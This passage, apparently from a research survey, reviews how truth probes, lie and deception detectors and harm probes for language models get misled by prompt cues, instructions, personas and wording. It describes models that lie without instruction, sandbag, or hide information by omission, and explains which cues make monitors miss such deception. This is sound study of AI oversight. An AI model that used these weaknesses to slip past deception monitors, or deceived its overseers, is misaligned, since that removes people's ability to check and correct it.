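The random word is still there because the model's representation of the label depends on it. If v_x is longer than v_t and perpendicular to it, the first principal component is v_x, and a probe along it sorts the reviews by the random word. Nothing in CCS rules out this probe, because its score for the "positive" text is the exact opposite of its score for the "negative" text, so the two probabilities sum to one.

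The loss therefore doesn't distinguish truth from the many other products of the label and some property of the question. As with Zou and colleagues' unlabelled pairs, the cue only had to be prominent, not correlated with the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues took activations at the last token, which is part of the random word or comes directly after it, so the distraction is about as strong as possible. They acknowledge that real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so drastic. A more realistic cue might be whether questions begin with "What" or "Why", which a researcher could easily overlook.

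### Alice's stated and implied opinions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural distraction, a character called Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt about an IMDb review contained "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. Stating her opinion once was enough for a clear effect in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but the instruction-trained T5 needed several repetitions.

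The probes may have found Alice's beliefs instead of the model's, or they may only detect whether two words match, as Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer. A probe that checks whether these words are the same will predict Alice's opinion without representing Alice. Having Alice express her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", would help separate the two explanations.

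In the next experiment, the prompt includes examples of Alice identifying the topics of DBpedia texts, and gives her anti-capitalism as the reason she avoids the answer "company". In one example, she classifies an audio company as an animal. The prompt doesn't include her opinion of the text being tested. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. Principal components and k-means mostly gave the right answer for companies as well.

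This result is harder to explain by matching words, but the CCS probes may have detected whether the final answer was the one the model predicted. After such a prompt, a good text predictor should predict that Alice will avoid "company". The probes would then again be tracking something closer to text probability than to anyone's beliefs.

The other models provide little support for the idea that CCS finds other characters' beliefs. CCS on the ordinary T5 mostly learned to tell companies from everything else, with or without Alice's politics in the prompt, and the instruction-trained T5 gave accurate answers in both cases. In the forum post, Farquhar and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to find other characters' beliefs using statements that implied a political stance. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, possibly because the model wasn't capable enough or because of a bug.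 Most of the team still gave a 90–95% probability that CCS can find such beliefs, which seems high given these results. The evidence that CCS finds prominent features is much stronger.

### Changing only the instructions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that someone might reasonably choose, with no deliberate distraction. They asked Chinchilla whether answers from TruthfulQA were true, using three versions of the prompt. In the default, they asked the question directly. The "literal" version began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" version attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for principal components and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the two T5 models, and accuracy on the ordinary T5 was mostly at chance.

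Farquhar and colleagues argue that instructions to read literally shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. A defender of CCS could reply that the model evaluated truth only because of the instructions. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS requires a model to actively evaluate the text, not just be able to.

A later experiment helps to decide between these views. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) ran the same three kinds of prompt with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims. Logistic regression with labels scored 81% with every prompt. CCS scored 66% with the default prompt, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor one, while the principal component scored 66%, 79% and 79%. The information was therefore available under the default prompt, but the unsupervised methods recovered less of it.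 The instructions seem to have made truth more prominent. This dependence on the prompt is a practical problem when nobody has the labels to find out which prompt works best.

### Many probes with the same accuracy

Burns hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could check each one. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested this by training twenty CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly from probe to probe. The decline was especially small on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that the model has many truth-like features and that CCS finds just one of them.

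Another of Roger's results suggests that the twenty probes needn't represent twenty different things. When he removed the mean difference between true and false texts from the activations, both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance. Removing that one direction therefore removed everything a linear probe could use. The twenty probes could each overlap a little with it and still be perpendicular to one another. Burns made a similar point in a reply under the post, saying he would treat the probes as equivalent if they sorted texts into true and false in roughly the same way. The twenty-probe experiment does show that removing the CCS direction from a model leaves most of the information about truth in place, so if removing it didn't change the model's behaviour, that would prove little.

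Roger also found that probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Part of the reason is that a probe's answers are swapped if it is wrong more often than right. A probe that is right 30% of the time therefore scores 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. But 50% is the wrong baseline for these experiments and makes CCS look more impressive than it is.

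The most damaging finding for the theory behind CCS is that its trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text, which has a loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2. The trained probes often violated the consistency requirement by rating the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question as both true or both false, but still classified the question correctly because they gave the correct version a higher probability.

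### Which part of the loss does the work?

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. They used LLaMA-2 7B and five datasets on which CCS works well, including three from Marks and Tegmark.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
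| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

CCS hardly needs its consistency term on most of these datasets, although that term was the method's main justification. Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. When Schouten and Bloem prevented this in other ways, accuracy with the consistency term alone was still low.

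They explain that consistency is easy to achieve. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every text gets an output near 0.5, so the two outputs in each pair sum to about one. The confidence term pushes the probe away from such directions and towards those with a lot of variation. In contrast pairs, one of those is often the feature the researcher wanted, but it can equally be the difference between "Banana" and "Shed".

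### Counting the contrasts in a dataset

Schouten and Bloem's remedy is to require consistency relative to how much the activations vary. For a given direction, let a and b be the scores of the two normalized activations in a pair. They compute

(a − b)² − (a² + b²) = −2ab

and add up the results over all pairs. The sum is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs. It is close to zero for a direction with almost no variation, so trivial consistency earns nothing. The direction with the largest sum is the solution to an *eigenproblem*, a standard calculation that needs no random starting point. The same calculation gives a whole list of perpendicular directions, each with an *eigenvalue* that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it.

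The consistency rule can't single out truth, but it can find things that variation alone misses. With activations from the full stop at the end of a text, the first principal component of the differences scored 56% on number comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews. The first direction from Schouten and Bloem's version of the rule scored 93%, 99% and 93%, and ordinary CCS did about as well.

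The eigenvalues also show whether a dataset isolates one feature. For the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, as expected if the paired texts differ in one main respect. In datasets where CCS gives unreliable results, the eigenvalues are more evenly spread.

On COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning in which each question offers two possible causes or effects of an event, CCS typically scored 55% and never more than 68% across 30 starting points. Two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the texts with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvalue's direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For instance, the options after "The host served dinner to his guests" were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The second direction identified the correct option 70% of the time. The pairs differed in sentiment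 as well as correctness, and sentiment was the stronger contrast.

By the same calculation, the reviews with random words should produce two large eigenvalues, one for truth and one for the combination of label and word. But a dataset with only one large eigenvalue isn't necessarily clean, because a cue that changes with truth in every pair merges with truth into one direction, as in the two-number model at ρ = 1.

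Schouten and Bloem applied the method to four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". It found counterparts of Bürger and colleagues' general and flipping truth directions, and a third direction for the presence of "not". Searching for consistency therefore produced three directions, and someone had to check the labels to know which one represented truth.

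### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distraction before training the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels the label and should cancel truth but keeps the random word. They then cluster these averages and normalize the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

The formula for the random words shows why this works. Within the "Banana" cluster, w is always +1, so the combination of label and word contributes the same amount to every "positive" text, and subtracting the cluster's average removes it. Truth still varies within the cluster, so its contribution remains.

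The table gives accuracy on IMDb reviews with Mistral-7B, first with ordinary normalization and then with normalization by cluster.

| Method | Random words, ordinary | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression trained on labels scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so a gap remains. Clustering made no real difference in the Professor Smith test, where the prompts had no distracting feature to remove.

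The repair depends on the distraction forming distinct clusters, as two random words do. A cue that varies gradually, such as length, might not form them. The repair can also remove truth if the cue correlates with the right answer. Suppose that every "Banana" review is favourable and every "Shed" review is unfavourable. Truth then contributes the same amount to every "positive" text in a cluster, and normalization removes it along with the cue. The method therefore works best when the cue is unrelated to truth, a case that labelled training already handles well.

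When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments, the distractions had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion lowered the accuracy of CCS, but only a few of the probes tracked her opinion. With other models, her opinion was often a distraction, but a smaller one. They couldn't reproduce the result for her implied opinion on any of three models, and CCS remained accurate. The experiment with random words replicated well, so it is the safest basis for the claim that prominent features can mislead CCS.

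### Later tests and what remains useful

According to Schouten and Bloem, Belrose and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that adds a requirement to the original rule, which is that paraphrases of a statement must get similar scores. This should help against cues that depend on exact wording, but it wouldn't exclude the opinion of a character such as Alice, because her opinion of a statement stays the same when the statement is rephrased. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect any method based on consistency, because a model that can represent another person's beliefs will probably represent them as following the same logical rules.

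Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use consistency to test probes after training. They trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, then measured whether a probe that accepts the safe statement also rejects the harmful one. If a probe gives the safe statement a probability of 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index of contradiction is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77.

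As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had separated the statements consistently, so those probes weren't responding to just any extra token. But in the example they give, "not" appears only in the safe statement, so a probe that detected "not" would also separate that pair and fail once "ttt" replaced it. Passing a consistency test therefore doesn't show that a probe responds to harm, although failing one is a good reason to distrust it.

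Farquhar and colleagues are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with making AI systems safe, and 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They still think contrast pairs could be useful, and later results support this view. Roger found that one CCS probe trained on all his datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, and Schouten and Bloem's method finds an accurate direction from several datasets without using labels.

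Such methods can reduce thousands of possible directions to a short list, but consistency alone can't identify which one represents knowledge. That takes some information about the right answers. A few labels from easy questions would be enough to reject "Banana" or the sentiment of an event. But the reason for avoiding labels was to separate what the model knows from what people generally believe, and these labels wouldn't do that because the two agree on easy questions.

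## Do lie and deception detectors respond to lying or to the training instructions?

Lies are hard to label because a false answer is a lie only if the model knows it is false. Pairs of honest and dishonest instructions avoid this problem by using the instruction as the label, but a probe trained on them may detect the instruction rather than the lie. Recent tests suggest that several well-known detectors do this at least in part, although some of their failures have other causes.

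### When the instruction is the label

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known probe of this kind. It is a logistic regression that uses the activations at each token of a factual statement, except the last five, to predict which instruction came before the statement. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much more complex scenarios, such as one in which a model hides insider trading.

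Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supplied the statements in these training pairs, so the model doesn't lie in them. They hoped the probe would learn to detect an intention to deceive, but it could also have learned to detect some other effect of the instruction.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the instruction matches what the model does when it writes its own answers. With equal numbers of both instructions, the label "dishonest" agrees with actual lying at a rate of

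½[(1 − d_honest) + d_dishonest]

where each d is the share of answers in which the model lies under that instruction. If the model always obeys, the rate is 1 and the two labels are identical. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Gemma 3 models told to give false answers gave correct ones 29–41% of the time. If they never lied when told to be honest, the instruction matched their behaviour in about 80–85% of cases.

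Those failed lies allow a direct test, because a lie detector should score them lower than successful lies. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe separated honest answers from successful lies with an AUROC of 0.998 and from failed lies with 0.999. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probe was therefore detecting the instruction, or some state that the instruction produces whether or not the model obeys. That state is presumably not an intention to deceive, because a model that ignored the instruction would have had no such intention.

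Jayabahu ran a similar control with inserted answers that gave no information, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still distinguished the two instructions. He also used such probes to rank a model's real answers under a deceptive instruction. The AUROC for separating lies from truthful answers was 0.607 with one held-out wording of the instruction and 0.080 with another.

The wording of the instruction pair generally has a large effect on how well a probe performs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies, and the Gemma experiment used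 dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers. Even so, changing the facts made little difference, as we'd expect if the probes learn mostly from the instructions.

### Falsehoods told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested detectors on falsehoods that models told while playing one of 15 personas with false beliefs. Some personas were real types, such as a flat-earther, and others came from fiction or history, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and a phrenologist. The system prompts described the persona but didn't dictate answers. Each persona got about 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs were wrong, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged.

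Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question in one short sentence, first as a helpful assistant and then as a persona. An AI judge and one of the researchers checked that the assistant's answer was right and the persona's was wrong. They kept 1,486 questions, which gives 8,916 responses.

In this form, the dataset has the same flaw as the instruction pairs, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. The "staunch conspiracy theorist" says in one text that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government faked it, so a detector can no longer tell the two apart by the prompt.

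This version also reverses two other cues. In the original, the true answer was the more probable of the two in 83% of pairs. Under the persona prompt, the false answer is the one the model would have written, and it's also the one that does what the prompt asks. To separate these cues, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller tests in which truth runs against one of them:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point. After 16 rounds with mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is much more probable than the right one.
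- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and explains that the reply may agree or disagree with her. One reply gives 42 and the other 13.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11]. In other examples, the prompt demands round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give the answer away.

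### How the detectors did

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes, plus a version of one that they adapted to conversations. Two of the eight use instruction pairs, one from Zou and colleagues and one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who also trained a probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, asked it afterwards whether it had lied, and took activations from its reply. Cundy and Gleave (2025) used the DolusChat dataset, which pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same prompt. Two very small probes each compare "yes" and "no" as answers to a single question.

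The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score near 0 again means a reversed ranking.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same, as conversations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
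| Instruction pairs (Zou) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-plays | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

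Six of the nine probes score well when the two answers have different prompts. When both answers have the same persona prompt, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe falls from 0.86 to 0.44, and the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.90 to 0.33. In both probes' training data, the instruction revealed the label. Zou and colleagues' probe falls much less on Llama, but on Gemma 3 it falls from 0.98 to 0.20.

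These drops aren't simply due to feeding a model text it wouldn't have written. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, the false answer was still one the model wouldn't have given, yet the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe 0.82.

On the compliance test, nearly every earlier probe rated wrong answers in the correct brackets as more truthful than correct answers in the wrong brackets. The one exception scored 0.20 with separate prompts and 0.00 on persona belief, so its success on the compliance test may be another reversal.

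Instruction pairs can't fully explain this failure. The probe trained on plain statements scored 0.07, and the one trained on DolusChat, where both answers follow the same prompt, scored 0.03. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that assistant training links dishonesty with disobedience because it teaches models to be honest. A simpler explanation may be that these probes respond to mistakes in general, including the wrong brackets. The pattern also depends on the model. On this test, two of the nine probes scored above chance in Gemma 3, and five did in Gemma 4.

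### A probe trained on orders to give the wrong answer

Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe is also a logistic regression. Two thirds of its training data are true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Half of these statements are negated, and each follows a request to state a fact. The remaining third are yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, one prompt contains an instruction to always answer "No", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The dataset includes this prompt with both answers, "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive.

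Truth goes with obedience in two thirds of these examples and with disobedience in one third, so the correlation between truth and obedience is about 1/3. As in the two-number model, a trained probe can use the exceptions to reduce its reliance on obedience, while the mean difference would keep a third of the obedience signal.

The probe scored at least 0.90 on both persona tests in all three models. Its near-perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the orders to answer wrongly reverse those cues. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contain no personas. Without the orders, the same kind of probe scored 0.89 on Llama with the shared persona prompt and 0.11 on compliance. Adding chemical symbols as a topic made almost no difference, so the orders seem to have caused the improvement.

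The results depended on token position as well as training data. For the plain-statement probe, taking activations from the marker at the end of the model's turn instead of the last token of the statement raised the AUROC with separate prompts from 0.63 to 0.90.

The three tests also do not cover every cue. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

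### Is a model lying when it plays a flat-earther?

All the persona scores depend on a disputable definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if the user asked it to play that role.

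Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition on the practical ground that a falsehood may mislead a user whatever produced it. But people don't usually call an actor a liar, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* treats it as a fault when deception probes react to harmless role-play and fiction. The same alarm would therefore be correct under von Klinski and colleagues' definition and a false alarm in the other paper. A developer who wants to catch false information might prefer their definition, but one who wants to catch scheming would get many false alarms from it.

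The definition of lying matters most for the persona-belief test. If lying means contradicting the active persona's beliefs, then Nora's honest answer is 13, and the probe that scored 0.00 was perfect. It matters less for the compliance test, because that test has no persona and 13 is the right answer to 7 + 6 under any definition. A wrong sum that a researcher inserts isn't obviously a lie, but a probe that rates it as more honest than the right sum isn't tracking truth.

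Fiction also makes the labels less clear. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and the answer is different in the Harry Potter books than in the real world. Von Klinski and colleagues found that their probe scored lowest on fictional personas in all three models, and it scored only 0.69 for the wizard in Gemma 3 with the shared prompt. They suggest that models may confuse facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

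### Lies that nobody asked for

Developers worry most about models that deceive without instructions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on such lies using the DolusChat scenarios, in which an AI assistant has sensitive information it could hide from the user. The detectors reached AUROCs of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B.

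They then separated the lies that followed an added instruction to deceive from those the models told without one. For each group they calculated a *paired AUC*, the chance that the deceptive answer in a scenario scores higher than the truthful answer in the same scenario. This removes differences between scenarios, which matter because the scenarios where models lie unprompted aren't a random sample.

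The detectors' paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies. On unprompted lies, it was 0.61 for the 8B model and 0.72 for the 70B model when the detectors were trained on the model's own answers, and 0.54 and 0.53 when they were trained on DolusChat's ready-made answers. At the threshold used in practice, the detectors flagged 9% of the unprompted lies in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model. These failures weren't visible in the overall scores because unprompted lies were rare, making up 271 of the 8B model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the 70B model's 2,928.

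Differences between the lies themselves are a more likely explanation for the gap than the detectors having learned to spot the instruction. DolusChat's ready-made answers come in pairs with the same prompt, so a detector trained on them had no instruction to learn from, yet it showed the same gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that the missed lies are subtle and work by omission, euphemism or selective framing.

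Some of the answers labeled deceptive may not be lies. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether a logistics system has kept donation shipments safe. Several shipments containing explosives got through, and the "deceptive" answer discloses this in nearly the same words as the truthful one. The detector gave both answers a score of 0.09. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that GPT-4o, their judge of deception, agreed with human labels on only 86% of DolusChat's answers. The gap in performance still shows that near-perfect detection of instructed lies is poor evidence that a detector will catch subtler ones.

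### Training on varied styles

If a probe fails because its training texts are too uniform, training it on more varied texts should help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* first tested probes trained on plain instruction pairs while the models wrote in eight styles, including pirate, poet and robot. The average AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. Larger models followed the style instructions more faithfully, which may have overwritten whatever signal the probes had learned to detect.

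The study then added texts in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Most of the 27B model's improvement came from moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34 for this experiment. Without any styled training data, the probe averaged 0.485 on the same four styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Adding the varied styles raised the average by only another 0.062, although this closed most of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1.

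The labels also still come from the instructions, so a probe trained on varied styles could simply have become better at recognizing a dishonest instruction in any style. The study treats this as the more likely explanation because the original probe gave similar scores to successful and failed lies.

### Choosing the parts of the activation that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve a probe without adding data. They trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-plays with Llama-3.1-8B and tested on two insider-trading datasets and one on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance in a test.

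1. Find the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations.
2. For each component, collect the eight texts with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest.
3. Ask a language model to describe the difference between the two groups and to rate from 1 to 10 how well it should carry over to other kinds of deception.
4. Do the rating twice, and keep the components that get the highest score both times. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.
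5. Train a new probe on the role-plays using only those 19 components.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Yoo and Skapars also used labels from the test domain to help choose components. The probe still learned its weights from the role-plays.

| Test dataset | All activations | Chosen by description | Chosen with test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
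| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve. A probe trained on the 81 rejected components did worse than one trained on the 19 selected ones, so the descriptions helped identify useful components. Choosing the components that mattered most to the original probe didn't help, which suggests that the original probe relied on features specific to the role-plays.

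The right-hand column doesn't prove that all three domains share a representation of deception. Yoo and Skapars computed it on examples they hadn't used to choose the components, but these came from the same dataset and would share its cues. They tested only one model and one source of training data, and they didn't check whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour.

### Narrow data or several kinds of deception?

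The strongest evidence that training data are at fault comes from a game that Jayabahu designed. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the answer the model should give are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one.

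In a Gemma 2 9B model trained with rewards to play the game, a last-layer probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked the true values in almost exactly the reverse order, as a probe for the required answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test activations. An ordinary linear probe could therefore detect the true values once the training data separated them from the required answers.

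The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. It may also have relied on a copy of the value from the prompt. In a version where an instructed Gemma model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation again reached 1.000 in later layers. But that model lied in only some of the rival conversations, and attempts to use reward to train models to lie in this version failed.

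*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues the opposing view, that deception consists of several things, so no single probe can catch them all. Probes trained on the standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The best single pair, chosen on separate examples, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to choose the pairs, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. They report better results from targeted probes on synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception in advance.

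Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also found very poor transfer. They trained six kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four datasets of lies. Each kind averaged between 0.41 and 0.48, whereas probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.93. More complex probes did no better than linear ones overall, so linearity doesn't seem to be the problem.

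Both views predict poor transfer, so poor transfer alone isn't evidence for one over the other. Scores far below 0.5 suggest a misleading cue, as with negated statements, because unrelated directions would leave a probe near chance. Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probes scored 0.13 and 0.14 on lies in which a model denies having dangerous knowledge, perhaps because such a denial resembles an honest refusal. The instruction-pair probe in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* scored 0.147 in the 27B model on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

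Von Klinski and colleagues' probe learned from simple facts and orders and still worked on falsehoods told in character, which also suggests that not every kind of lie needs its own detector. But all those falsehoods contradict something the model would otherwise affirm. An answer can also mislead by saying only true things and leaving out the one that matters, and a probe for whether statements are true would have nothing to detect in it. Broader training data can't fix that unless it also changes what the probe is supposed to detect.

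*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends that organizations decide which kinds of deception they fear and use a probe matched to each. They therefore need to know the kinds in advance and have labelled examples to test whether each probe matches. Such examples are scarce for unprompted deception, and people and AI judges may disagree about which ones are deceptive, as with the DolusChat answers.

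## What do probes learn when the two classes come from different sources?

Researchers usually train a harm probe on a published set of harmful requests and a separate set of everyday, harmless ones. The two sets also differ in phrasing, topic and format, so a probe can tell them apart without detecting harm. Probes for *evaluation awareness*, meaning whether a model registers that it is being tested, often have the same flaw because their training data contrast benchmark questions with ordinary chats.

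### Near-perfect harm probes that miss most harmful requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe was trained on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests, such as Alpaca, using the last layer's activation at the last token. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out requests from the same two sets.

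Wording alone was nearly enough to tell the two classes apart. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, report that the label can also be predicted from the wording in many other public safety datasets. On some of these, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached a near-perfect AUROC with only 32 labelled examples.

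Wang and colleagues then tested their probes on requests from other sources. The table shows accuracies for two of the models. All the probes in it were trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same two sets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
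| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

An accuracy of 0.4% on AdvBench means that the probe classified 99.6% of the harmful requests as harmless. A probe that classified every text as harmless would score 0% on AdvBench and 100% on Dolly, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the probe ranks requests backwards, as an AUROC near 0 would. The probe may rank requests better than the accuracies suggest and have its cut-off in the wrong place for new data, but a filter with that cut-off would still be useless.

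Phrasing may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions is mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that learned to distinguish questions from commands would classify most of AdvBench as harmless.

### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

To test whether the probes relied on form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Gemma-3-4b trained on AdvBench and Dolly scored 100% on the original test requests and 27.5% on the rewritten ones. The rewritten requests are all harmless, so the probe wrongly flagged 72.5% of them as harmful. Across three models and eight dataset combinations, accuracy on the rewritten requests ranged from 8% to 37%.

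Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to two cues, *instructional patterns* and *trigger words*. Instructional patterns are the phrasing and layout typical of a set of harmful requests. To isolate this cue, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewritten requests, changing the sentence structure but keeping the harmless meaning. After paraphrasing, accuracy on AdvBench rose from 24.4% to 82.7% for Gemma-3-4b, from 20.6% to 96.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.4% to 99.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

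The paraphrases may have changed more than structure. The first set of instructions for GPT-4o called for harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Paraphrasing could have repaired such odd phrases, which may explain some of the improvement. Content also influenced the probes somewhat, because a probe that detected only structure would have flagged almost all the rewritten requests.

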